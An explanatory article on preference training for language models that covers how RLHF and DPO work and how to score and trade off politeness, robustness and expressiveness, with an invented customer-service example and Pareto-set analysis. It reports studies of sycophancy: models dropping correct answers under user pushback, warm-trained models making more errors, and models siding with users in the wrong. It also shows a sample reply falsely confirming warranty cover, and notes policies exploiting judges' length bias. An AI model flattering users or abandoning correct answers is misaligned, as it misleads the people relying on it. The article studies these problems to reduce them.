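# Balancing politeness, robustness and expressiveness when ranking language-model responses for training

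## How models learn from ranked responses, and the three qualities at issue

In preference training, developers show a language model which of several responses to the same prompt is better. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and normally after a round of imitation, where it learns to copy good example answers. Much of a chat assistant's manner comes from preference training, including how warmly it writes and whether it keeps to a correct answer when a user objects.

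"Better" can mean several things, though. If one reply to an upset customer is kind but wrong and another is correct but cold, whoever ranks them must decide how much each fault matters. Ranking responses on politeness, robustness (roughly, holding firm on what is correct) and expressiveness is harder still. Often no response is best on all three, so developers choose whichever defensible compromise suits the setting. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on exactly these three qualities together. The evidence comes from studies of two of them, or of similar qualities such as humour and harmlessness, and applies here by analogy.

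### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and researchers call this mapping from prompts to probabilities a policy. To train the model on preferences, developers sample several responses to one prompt and have people or another language model compare them. The basic unit of the resulting data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

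Such labels are noisy, because people disagree. Most methods therefore treat a label as the outcome of a weighted coin toss, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Give each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*. The probability that a judge prefers the first response is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

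where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters: add ten points to both responses and the prediction stays the same.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this formula in three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, for about 13,000 prompts. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and on these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that gives a response a numerical score. Its loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), with *w* for the preferred response and *l*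 for the other, so the loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. In the last step the policy wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here π_θ is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference model (the policy as it was after training on demonstrations), and D_KL measures how far π_θ has diverged from π_ref. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

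It is also a lot of machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning can both go. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Solve for the score instead, however, and

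$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z cancels. What is left is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). If ρ(y) is the policy's probability for response *y* divided by the reference model's, the loss, averaged over the preference pairs, is

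$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The reference model is the baseline, so a response's implicit reward depends only on how much its probability has changed since training began, however likely it was beforehand. At the start, the policy and reference are the same, both logarithms are zero, and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The prediction rises to 67% with β = 0.5 but only to 53% with β = 0.1, so with a smaller β the policy has to move further from the reference to reach the same prediction. Rafailov and colleagues note that the update is strongest for pairs that the policy orders wrongly.

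DPO has since become a standard alternative to RLHF for models whose weights anyone can download, according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Some developers combine the approaches. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes training by imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The team built the preference pairs for its reasoning model without a judge. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every preferred response, and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected one. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, further imitation of the large model's responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same kind of responses, paired with the small model's, raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9, so the useful signal came from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

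### What a single label leaves out

That contrast includes every difference between the two responses, whether or not the labeler cared about it. If a labeler prefers a blunt correct answer to a kind wrong one, DPO raises the probability of the whole answer, including its bluntness. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) explains that the standard loss therefore trains the model in the wrong direction on any quality where the preferred response was the worse of the two.

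The side effects can be hard to spot in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Yet only 4% of the training examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed the assistant caving in. The increase more likely came from how much of the data was built, by pairing a preferred response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gave way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and when the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6%. Favoring the larger model's responses was meant to make the trained model more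 capable, but it apparently also made it more compliant.

A single score can represent labelers' shared compromise quite well if they all weigh the qualities in the same way and there is enough data to average out noise of this kind. It cannot represent any other compromise, which becomes a problem when priorities change. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team "really" cared about. A reward model trained only on overall rankings cannot be adjusted for such a change. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) makes the more general argument that each criterion ranks the responses in its own way and that, in general, no single scoring function reproduces all of those rankings,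 so a yes-or-no comparison loses information about the trade-off.

Combining more signals into one score doesn't obviously help either. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that when scores are summed, a high score on one dimension can hide a serious violation on another. A ChatGPT update that made the model too eager to please seems at least related. OpenAI described the update in *expanding on sycophancy*, which Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog on 2 May. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the eagerness in check.

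The alternative is to keep a separate score for each quality, in a list called a score vector. For example, the experiments in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) use a public reward model that rates a response from 0 to 100 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty, complexity and verbosity. Separate labels cost more to collect, which may be one reason the single label persists. Paunova (2025) estimates in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* that they cost two to three times as much. A score vector also leaves the choice of the winning response to a later step, where people can inspect how it is made.

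### Politeness, robustness and expressiveness

Politeness is how much a response's wording respects the user's feelings and standing. If a user's program won't run, "There's a bracket missing on line 4, an easy one to overlook" is a polite reply. "You forgot a bracket on line 4. Try reading your own code" gives the same help but is impolite.

Politeness is different from agreement, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The reply "Many people think so, since it's the bigger city, but the capital is Canberra" disagrees politely, while "Obviously it's Sydney, why even ask?" agrees rudely. Researchers use the word sycophancy for pleasing the user at the expense of the truth. Blank and colleagues follow earlier work in splitting it into excessive praise and abandoning a correct answer, neither of which politeness requires.

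Robustness is how consistently a model's responses stay correct and permissible when the user's wording, mood or pressure changes. Suppose an assistant has said that 17 × 6 is 102 and the user snaps that this is wrong. The reply "It is 102: ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42" is robust because it keeps the correct answer, while "Sorry, you're right, it's 112" gives it up under pressure.

If the assistant had begun with 112, the same firmness would have been stubbornness. A robust assistant keeps to what is correct, so it changes its answer when the user offers a good argument or a new fact, but not merely because the user is cross. Existing tests tend to cover only part of this. Blank and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models had answered correctly, challenged each answer with 11 objections of varying force, and counted the correct answers that the models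 gave up. This measures firmness well, but a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score, so a full test of robustness also needs cases where the assistant is wrong and the user is right.

Expressiveness is how vivid, emotionally varied and individual in style a response is. In a story, "All night the rain drummed its fingers on the roof" is shorter and more expressive than the flat "There was a large amount of rain during the night, and it continued until the morning."

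Judges often reward length for its own sake. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where positive values mean the judge favoured the longer response, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter response at −0.12. Expressiveness scores from the first three models may therefore measure padding.

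Length explains little in the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, where preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The preferred responses were slightly more joyful and affectionate in tone, but no single feature separated the two groups. It seems safest to hold length roughly constant when comparing styles.

### Six responses to one customer

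In this invented example, with invented numbers, a customer has dropped a phone and cracked the screen. The warranty covers manufacturing faults but not this kind of damage. The customer insists that it applies and presses the company's assistant to confirm it. The assistant produces six candidate responses. People or a scoring model give each response a score from 0 to 10 on each quality, where higher is better.

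| | Response | Politeness | Robustness | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm so sorry, what a rotten thing to happen! You may well be right about the warranty, so please send it in and we'll do our very best for you." | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | "No. The warranty covers faults, not gravity, and asking again won't mend the glass." | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | "That's a nasty crack, and I see why you're annoyed. The warranty doesn't usually cover screens, but there might be an exception." | 5 | 5 | 5 |
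| D | "Ah, the fatal kiss of phone and pavement! The warranty gods seldom weep for broken glass, but rattle their gates and who knows?" | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| E | "The warranty generally excludes screen damage. Submit a claim if you disagree." | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| F | "Oh no, your poor phone! Yes, you're right, the warranty should take care of that, so pop it in the post." | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The robustness scores depend on how firmly each response states the key fact. B states it outright. C and E soften it with "usually" and "generally", D leaves room for doubt, A hints that the customer may be right, and F nearly confirms the false claim. A single reply shows only how the content held up against this version of the request, so a fuller score would require testing the same request in several wordings and moods. D loses points on politeness for joking about the customer's loss, but the same joke earns it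 a 9 for expressiveness. F does no better than A on any of the three qualities.

A ranking can only order sampled responses, and none of these six is kind, firm and lively all at once. Such a reply is possible under the three definitions, and a good human agent could surely write one.

Suppose a labeler has to choose between A and B. Each response's three scores add up to 18, so a reward model that had learned exactly those totals would put the chance of preferring A at 50%. But A scores six points higher on politeness, B scores six points higher on robustness, and they tie on expressiveness. If we record each quality separately, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, A's result against B is (1, −1, 0). If the labeler picks A, training pushes the assistant towards gentler wording, but also towards hinting at free repairs that the warranty excludes. Picking B pushes it towards telling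 the truth about the warranty, but also towards jokes like the one about gravity.

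## How the three qualities are measured, and where they conflict

Ranking responses on politeness, robustness and expressiveness first requires a way to score each quality. Politeness is probably the easiest to score because most of the evidence is in the wording. Robustness is harder because it concerns how a model behaves across many versions of a request, and a labeler usually sees only one. The choice of measure also affects how much the qualities appear to conflict, because a careless measure of warmth can count agreement as kindness.

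### Scoring politeness

Many measures of politeness draw on a theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1987. People have what the theory calls face, a social self-image that they want others to respect, and ordinary acts such as refusing or correcting someone can threaten it. Speakers can soften the threat with positive politeness, which affirms the listener, for instance through a compliment or a show of interest. They can also use negative politeness, which reduces the imposition through hedges and indirect phrasing, or they can speak bluntly. In the phone example, "what a rotten thing to happen!" in response A is positive politeness, the "usually" in response C is negative politeness, and response B is blunt.

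A single politeness score combines two strategies that suit different occasions. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, give the example of "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal". This is conventionally polite, but it may seem cold where a colleague would have praised the idea before suggesting a change.

Trained classifiers detect signs of these politeness strategies in text. Wang, Papangelis and colleagues (2020), in *Can You be More Social?*, applied one to text messages in which support staff at a ride-sharing company guided new drivers through registration. The classifier, which other researchers had trained on messages labelled for politeness, uses features such as thanks, apologies and "please" to score each message from 0 to 1. "Please download the Partner app to confirm your account" scores 0.27. A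 message that scores 0.97 contains a greeting, an introduction, the good news that a background check has gone through, and a request beginning "Could you please". It is also several times as long, so these examples alone don't show how much of the score is due to courtesy.

After controlling for message length, the driver's age and other factors, the researchers found in the company's data that drivers who received politer messages were more likely to reply within 24 hours and to complete a first trip within a week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the politeness score measures something drivers respond to.

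Instead of giving each reply an absolute score, researchers can ask people which of two replies they prefer. Zhao and Hawkins had 156 people write replies in socially delicate situations, such as giving someone feedback on their piano playing, and collected replies to the same situations from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B. A panel of 156 evaluators preferred the language models' replies in 66% of trials. People can make these comparisons easily, but researchers can't tell from them why a reply won. Zhao and Hawkins needed a separate linguistic analysis to find that the models relied too much on hedging and indirectness, even in positive situations where people would rather build rapport.

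### Scoring robustness

To score a policy for robustness, take a question and write *n* versions of it, v₁ to vₙ, that all have the same right answer. Then sample replies from the policy π and work out

$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid v_i)}\big[\,y \text{ is correct and permissible}\,\big],$$

the average share of replies that hold up. The average can hide a weak spot, though. Suppose the phone company's assistant gets the warranty rule right in 95% of its replies to a calm customer, 90% to a hurried one and 40% to a tearful one. It averages 75%, which sounds tolerable unless you are the tearful customer. A developer could report the lowest figure as well, or the drop of 55 points from calm to tearful, which separates giving way from simply not knowing the rule.

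Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) built a test of this kind in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They asked each question plainly and with eight added contexts, in which the user sounded happy, sad or angry, expressed closeness, deference or superiority towards the model, or described the stakes as high or low. Each of these nine versions came with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, which makes 18 conditions. They measured sycophancy as the increase in the error rate when the false belief was added, so questions that the model gets wrong either way cancel out. The user never stated a correct belief, so the test would not have penalized a model for habitually contradicting users.

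Researchers can also vary the user's politeness. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) released PLUM, a corpus of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts fall into five categories: positive politeness, negative politeness, positive impoliteness, negative impoliteness and bluntness. A language model drafted the prompts and human annotators revised them. The annotators agreed well on each prompt's category, with an average kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then gave the prompts to five models under three kinds of conversation history, producing 22,500 responses.

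Polite prompts raised average response quality by up to 11%, but the best tone varied by language. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. The eight measures of quality included coherence, depth and readability but not factual accuracy, so the results don't show whether a user's tone affects accuracy.

Neither kind of test helps a labeler who has one prompt and six responses to rank. As a proxy, the labeler can judge whether each response holds to the facts under the pressure in that prompt. The robustness scores in the phone example are proxies of this kind, and they measure robustness only because the customer is pressing a false claim. If the customer had calmly asked what the warranty covers, any correct answer would have received full marks and the score would have measured only accuracy. Even under pressure, the proxy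 can't show whether a policy that produced response B for this customer would produce response F for the next one. It makes sense to use the proxy to rank responses and then test the trained policy on reworded prompts.

### Scoring expressiveness

Expressiveness has the least settled measures of the three. One option is to count emotional language, which Wang and colleagues did with VADER, a tool that uses a word list and some grammatical rules to estimate what proportions of a text are positive, negative and neutral. VADER scores "Nice! The 2 links I sent you will be your best friends", followed by a few more cheerful words, as 49% positive and 51% neutral. But a word list handles imagery poorly, and might well count "fatal" in response D as negative.

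Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth, which overlaps with both politeness and expressiveness, more indirectly. They used GPT-2, a small and old language model, to estimate how probable a text is after openings like "My friend said" and after openings like "The stranger said". The first group also included lovers, mentors and idols, and the second enemies, examiners and dictators. The more probable a text is after the first group of openings relative to the second, the higher its warmth score. Human raters agreed with the measure that the retrained models' outputs were warmer. A formal apology would probably score low on this measure, however polite it was.

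Developers tend to use a language model to judge replies written for characters and personas. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2026), a paper on role-playing, gave GPT-4o a persona, a question, a reply and a written rubric. One rubric, style compliance, measures how well the reply matches the character's language, tone and expressive traits, so a reply from a taciturn sea captain scores well if it is terse. This rubric captures individual style, which is one part of expressiveness, but it doesn't measure vividness unless the persona is supposed to be vivid. Developers of a help desk assistant without a persona would first have to write down what voice they want.

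### Judge error and mismatched scales

Ibrahim and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, but on factual questions, where it had a known right answer to compare with, and they checked its marks against human annotations of 470 outputs. A style judge has no right answer to compare with, and its errors can be systematic. For example, Liao and colleagues warn that the bias towards length can also inflate the marks for a character's knowledge. Averaging several ratings reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias towards length, which a policy in training can learn to exploit.

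The scale used for each score can also change the ranking, even when the responses stay the same. Responses A and B tie at 18 points when all three scores run from 0 to 10. If the politeness scores came from a classifier that runs from 0 to 1 instead, A's politeness score would drop from 9 to 0.9 and B's from 3 to 0.3, and B would win by 15.3 to 9.9.

The usual remedy is to standardise each quality by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, as Wang and colleagues did for their variables. Across the six phone responses, this brings A and B back to a near tie, with totals of 0.92 and 0.93. But the result depends on which responses are in the set. A's expressiveness is 0.09 standard deviations above the mean of all six. Without the flamboyant response D, it is 0.69 standard deviations above the mean of the remaining five. Standardising against a large, fixed collection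 of responses avoids most of this dependence. It still treats one standard deviation of politeness as worth the same as one of robustness, and a developer may disagree.

### Kindness against information

No experiment on all three qualities is available, so the evidence of conflict mostly concerns two at a time. Yoon and colleagues (2020) devised a mathematical account of the conflict between politeness and truth to explain how people talk when the truth is unwelcome. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later fitted it to language models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*.

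A friend has baked a bad cake and asks how it was. In the simpler half of the account, a speaker who knows the true quality *s* chooses an utterance *u* with probability

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\phi \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s \mid u)}[V(s)]\big]\Big).$$

L₀ is a listener who takes words literally. The first term is high when the words lead this listener to the truth, and the second when they lead the listener to believe something pleasant. V(s) is the pleasantness of each quality level, which Murthy and colleagues set equal to its number of stars. The weight φ runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the better option.

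As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose the cake deserves one star out of five and the speaker can say either "terrible", which fits only one star, or "not amazing", which fits one to four stars. After hearing "terrible", a listener with no prior opinion is certain the cake deserves one star. After "not amazing", the listener gives one star a 25% chance and expects 2.5 stars on average. The information terms are log 1 = 0 for "terrible" and log 0.25 = −1.39 for "not amazing", and the kindness terms are 1 and 2.5. With α = 1 and φ = 0.8, the speaker says "terrible" 69% of the time. At φ = 0.3, the speaker says "not amazing" 65% of the time. The two phrases are equally likely at about φ = 0.52.

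The full version adds a more sophisticated speaker, who knows that listeners think about motives. This speaker's utility is

$$\omega_{\mathrm{inf}} \log P_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_1}(s \mid u)}[V(s)] + \omega_{\mathrm{pre}} \log P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u),$$

where L₁ is a listener who asks what sort of speaker would have chosen these words. The third term is self-presentation: the speaker wants to come across as someone with a particular balance φ between truth and kindness. "Not amazing" does this rather well, since it hints that the cake was poor and also that the speaker took trouble to be gentle.

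In the original experiment, people chose among eight phrases that combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Those who wanted to be both informative and kind about something bad used more indirect, negated phrases. Murthy and colleagues report that the fitted weight on self-presentation was 0.62 for people who aimed to be informative, 0.44 for those who aimed to be kind, and 0.54 for those who aimed to be both. People projected a fairly even balance between informativeness and kindness under the informative goal (φ = 0.49), and leaned towards kindness under the other two (0.37 and 0.36).

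On this account, the conflict is inherent only when the truth is unwelcome. If the cake is superb, "amazing" is both the kindest and most informative thing to say. The short list of phrases also makes the conflict look worse than it is, because a longer reply can call the cake dry and praise the icing. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and language models answer in their own words, only 42% of the 1,248 responses used the simple adjective pattern, and only 6.6% of those relied on negation.

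Zhao and Hawkins also gave the original multiple-choice task to eleven language models. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank order, while the correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.11. The better models chose "wasn't terrible" over "was bad" in the same circumstances as people did. But when the goal was purely to inform, people often chose "was bad", while the models sometimes still chose softer wording. If models also do this at help desks, a developer can't assume that an instruction to be direct will remove every hedge.

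Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at different levels of reasoning effort. Reasoning variants put more weight on information than on kindness. Prompts that asked for one or the other shifted the weights in the expected direction, but more than the same goals shifted people's. The researchers then trained two smaller open models on two preference datasets, each with two algorithms (DPO and a reinforcement-learning method, PPO), and refitted the weights at checkpoints during training. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than either the preference data or the algorithm. If this holds more widely, ranking data affects the balance between truth and kindness less than one might hope, and some of the conflict a developer finds comes from the base model.

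### What warmth training did to accuracy

In the warmth experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of training for manner alone. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response to be warmer while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals, then trained five models to imitate the warm versions: GPT-4o, Qwen-32B, Mistral-Small and two sizes of Llama.

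The questions came from tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. In one example that the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) published with the study, the original model's reply confirms that the Apollo moon landings were real, while the warm model's reply says that opinions differ.

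The gap also depended on what the user disclosed:

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The plain question | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract and the institute's press release describe the size of the study's effect differently. The abstract gives a rise in the error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the averages are lower. The press release gives "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase. If the error rate starts at 20%, a rise of 10 percentage points brings it to 30%, but a rise of 10 per cent brings it only to 22%. The average relative increase on plain questions was 60.3%.

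To test whether retraining in any style would raise error rates, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The effect on these cold models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13. The warm models were generally as capable as before. They did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

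So the damage seems to come from warmth, at least as the researchers defined it. Their definition included empathy and an informal register, but also validating language, which is already close to agreement. A developer who trained for politeness without the validation might see a smaller effect, but the experiment can't show whether that is true. The researchers also acknowledge that the cold style may have differed from the warm one in ways other than warmth.

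The conflict may be learned rather than inherent. The warm rewrites were supposed to be as accurate as the originals, so the models had little opportunity to learn false answers from them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to link warmth with accommodation, because warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction in human writing, and human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in previous rounds of training. Retraining for warm wording could then have strengthened the accommodating behaviour too. The Olmo 3 models fit this explanation, since they became more compliant although their preference data contained no examples of giving in.

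Instructing three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them, produced similar but weaker and less consistent losses. This also suggests that the models already contained an association. If so, the conflict comes from the training data, and different data might reduce it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

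### Why raters reward agreement

Human raters' ratings show signs that the raters are part of the cause. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 models endorse what users say they have done. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In a typical case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

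The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the crowd had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Participants who received flattering replies felt more in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and up to 62% in the imagined disputes, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back.

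The step from 2 to 3 on a seven-point rating scale may not equal the step from 6 to 7. Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that doesn't assume equal steps and reached the same conclusions.

If a preference dataset consists of these users' ratings, this judge error will lead training to favour replies that tell people they were right. Paid labelers who rank replies to somebody else's message may be less swayed by agreement, but the experiments didn't test them. All the participants were in the United States, and every reply either endorsed or criticised the user.

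In one of their experiments, with 804 participants, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately, so that some people read warm criticism and others read neutral-sounding endorsement. The warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or how highly they rated the reply. The effects came from agreement. This is fairly good evidence that politeness and robustness need not conflict, since the researchers managed to produce replies that were both warm and critical. It also means that a friendlier tone may not be enough to make raters like an unwelcome answer, so robustness needs its own score, preferably from someone who checks the facts and has no stake in the dispute.

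### Style against substance

The closest evidence on expressiveness comes from role-playing, where a model has to speak as a given character. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o score replies on style compliance, basic dialogue skill and persona knowledge, meaning whether a reply fits the character and what the character would know. They observed a conflict between knowledge and style. Long, structured replies, such as those with bullet points, tend to score well on knowledge but don't match how most characters speak.

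The researchers started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several replies to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If the score is an equally weighted sum of several qualities, it doesn't show which qualities each reply did well on. Replies that score (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) on three qualities have the same total, so training treats them alike, even when the current aim is to improve the first quality, on which the third reply scored 0.

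Their alternative, multi-objective alignment (MOA), changes the weights during training. At each step it fits a straight line to each quality's recent average scores and compares the current average with that line. The quality furthest above its own trend becomes the pivot and gets the most weight, on the assumption that it is currently the easiest to improve. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the three replies above total 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. MOA then keeps the largest set of replies that rank in the same order on the pivot as on the weighted total, and ignores the rest. A reply that is poor on the pivot therefore can't gain much from its other scores.

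Two further changes concern the replies themselves. The model writes out the character's thoughts before answering, and each group of replies includes some from a stronger, closed-source model. Liao and colleagues compared several ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on two role-playing benchmarks called PersonaGym and RoleMRC:

| Training | PersonaGym average (out of 5) | RoleMRC knowledge (out of 1) | RoleMRC style (out of 1) |
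|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.58 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 4.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 4.34 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Imitation, then MOA | 4.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Knowledge and style both improved under MOA, so training had not yet reached a point where improving one required worsening the other. Most of the improvement came from having better replies to learn from, and only part from the new multi-objective weighting. With the written thoughts and borrowed replies but without that weighting, the PersonaGym average was already 4.70, compared with 4.34 for plain GRPO. Language models scored the replies in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect those models' preferences.

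Persona knowledge also differs from robustness. A model playing a medieval monk can stay in character by insisting that the sun goes round the Earth, but a help desk assistant needs to be correct. The study shows that style and content can conflict and that better training can reduce the conflict, but it doesn't show whether an expressive assistant stays accurate when a user pressures it.

There is even less evidence on whether politeness and expressiveness conflict. The hedging that Zhao and Hawkins found suggests that the answer depends on the kind of politeness. Hedges and indirect phrases tend to make a reply less expressive, as in response C, whereas sympathy and praise can make it more expressive, as in response A. Humour is harder to classify, as the joke in response D shows.

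## Why there is a set of acceptable responses and no single best one

Even with perfect scores, a developer can't identify the best of the six replies to the phone customer without deciding how many points of politeness a point of robustness is worth. A few comparisons don't require that decision. For example, F does no better than A on any quality, so the scores give no reason to choose it. Once the developer has discarded responses like F, they can't narrow the choice further using the scores alone.

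### Dominance and the Pareto set

Write s_k(y) for the score of response *y* on quality *k*. Response *y* dominates response *y′* if

$$s_k(y) \ge s_k(y') \text{ for every } k \quad\text{and}\quad s_k(y) > s_k(y') \text{ for at least one } k.$$

The Pareto set contains every response that no available alternative dominates, and the score vectors of its members form the Pareto front. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines the same terms for whole policies, using a policy's expected performance on each objective instead of one response's scores. The requirement that a dominating option be strictly better on at least one objective matters when scores tie. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) omits this requirement and counts a policy as dominated whenever another is no worse on any objective. Taken literally, this definition would make two policies with identical scores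 exclude each other from the Pareto set.

Among the six responses, C dominates E because it scores higher on politeness (5 to 4) and expressiveness (5 to 3) and ties on robustness. A dominates F because it scores one point higher on both politeness and robustness and ties on expressiveness. A, B, C and D remain, because in any pair of them each response scores higher than the other on at least one criterion.

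Belonging to the set means only that no available response is better all round. Response A hints that the customer may be right about a false claim, yet it belongs because no other response is as polite. A reply that scored 10 for politeness and 0 for everything else would belong too. Membership also depends on which other responses are available. If the assistant had never produced A, nothing would dominate F, so F would join the set even though it nearly confirms the false claim. Adding a better response can also remove a member. A seventh response that scored 6 on every quality would dominate C, though A, B and D would stay.

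The set tends to grow as a developer scores more qualities, because each one gives a response another way to avoid being dominated. If only politeness is scored, the set contains only A. Adding robustness brings in B and C, and adding expressiveness brings in D. Dominance also became rarer with more rewards in an experiment on image generators. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their trained model's image beat the baseline's on every reward in 48% of cases with two rewards, but in only 17% with four.

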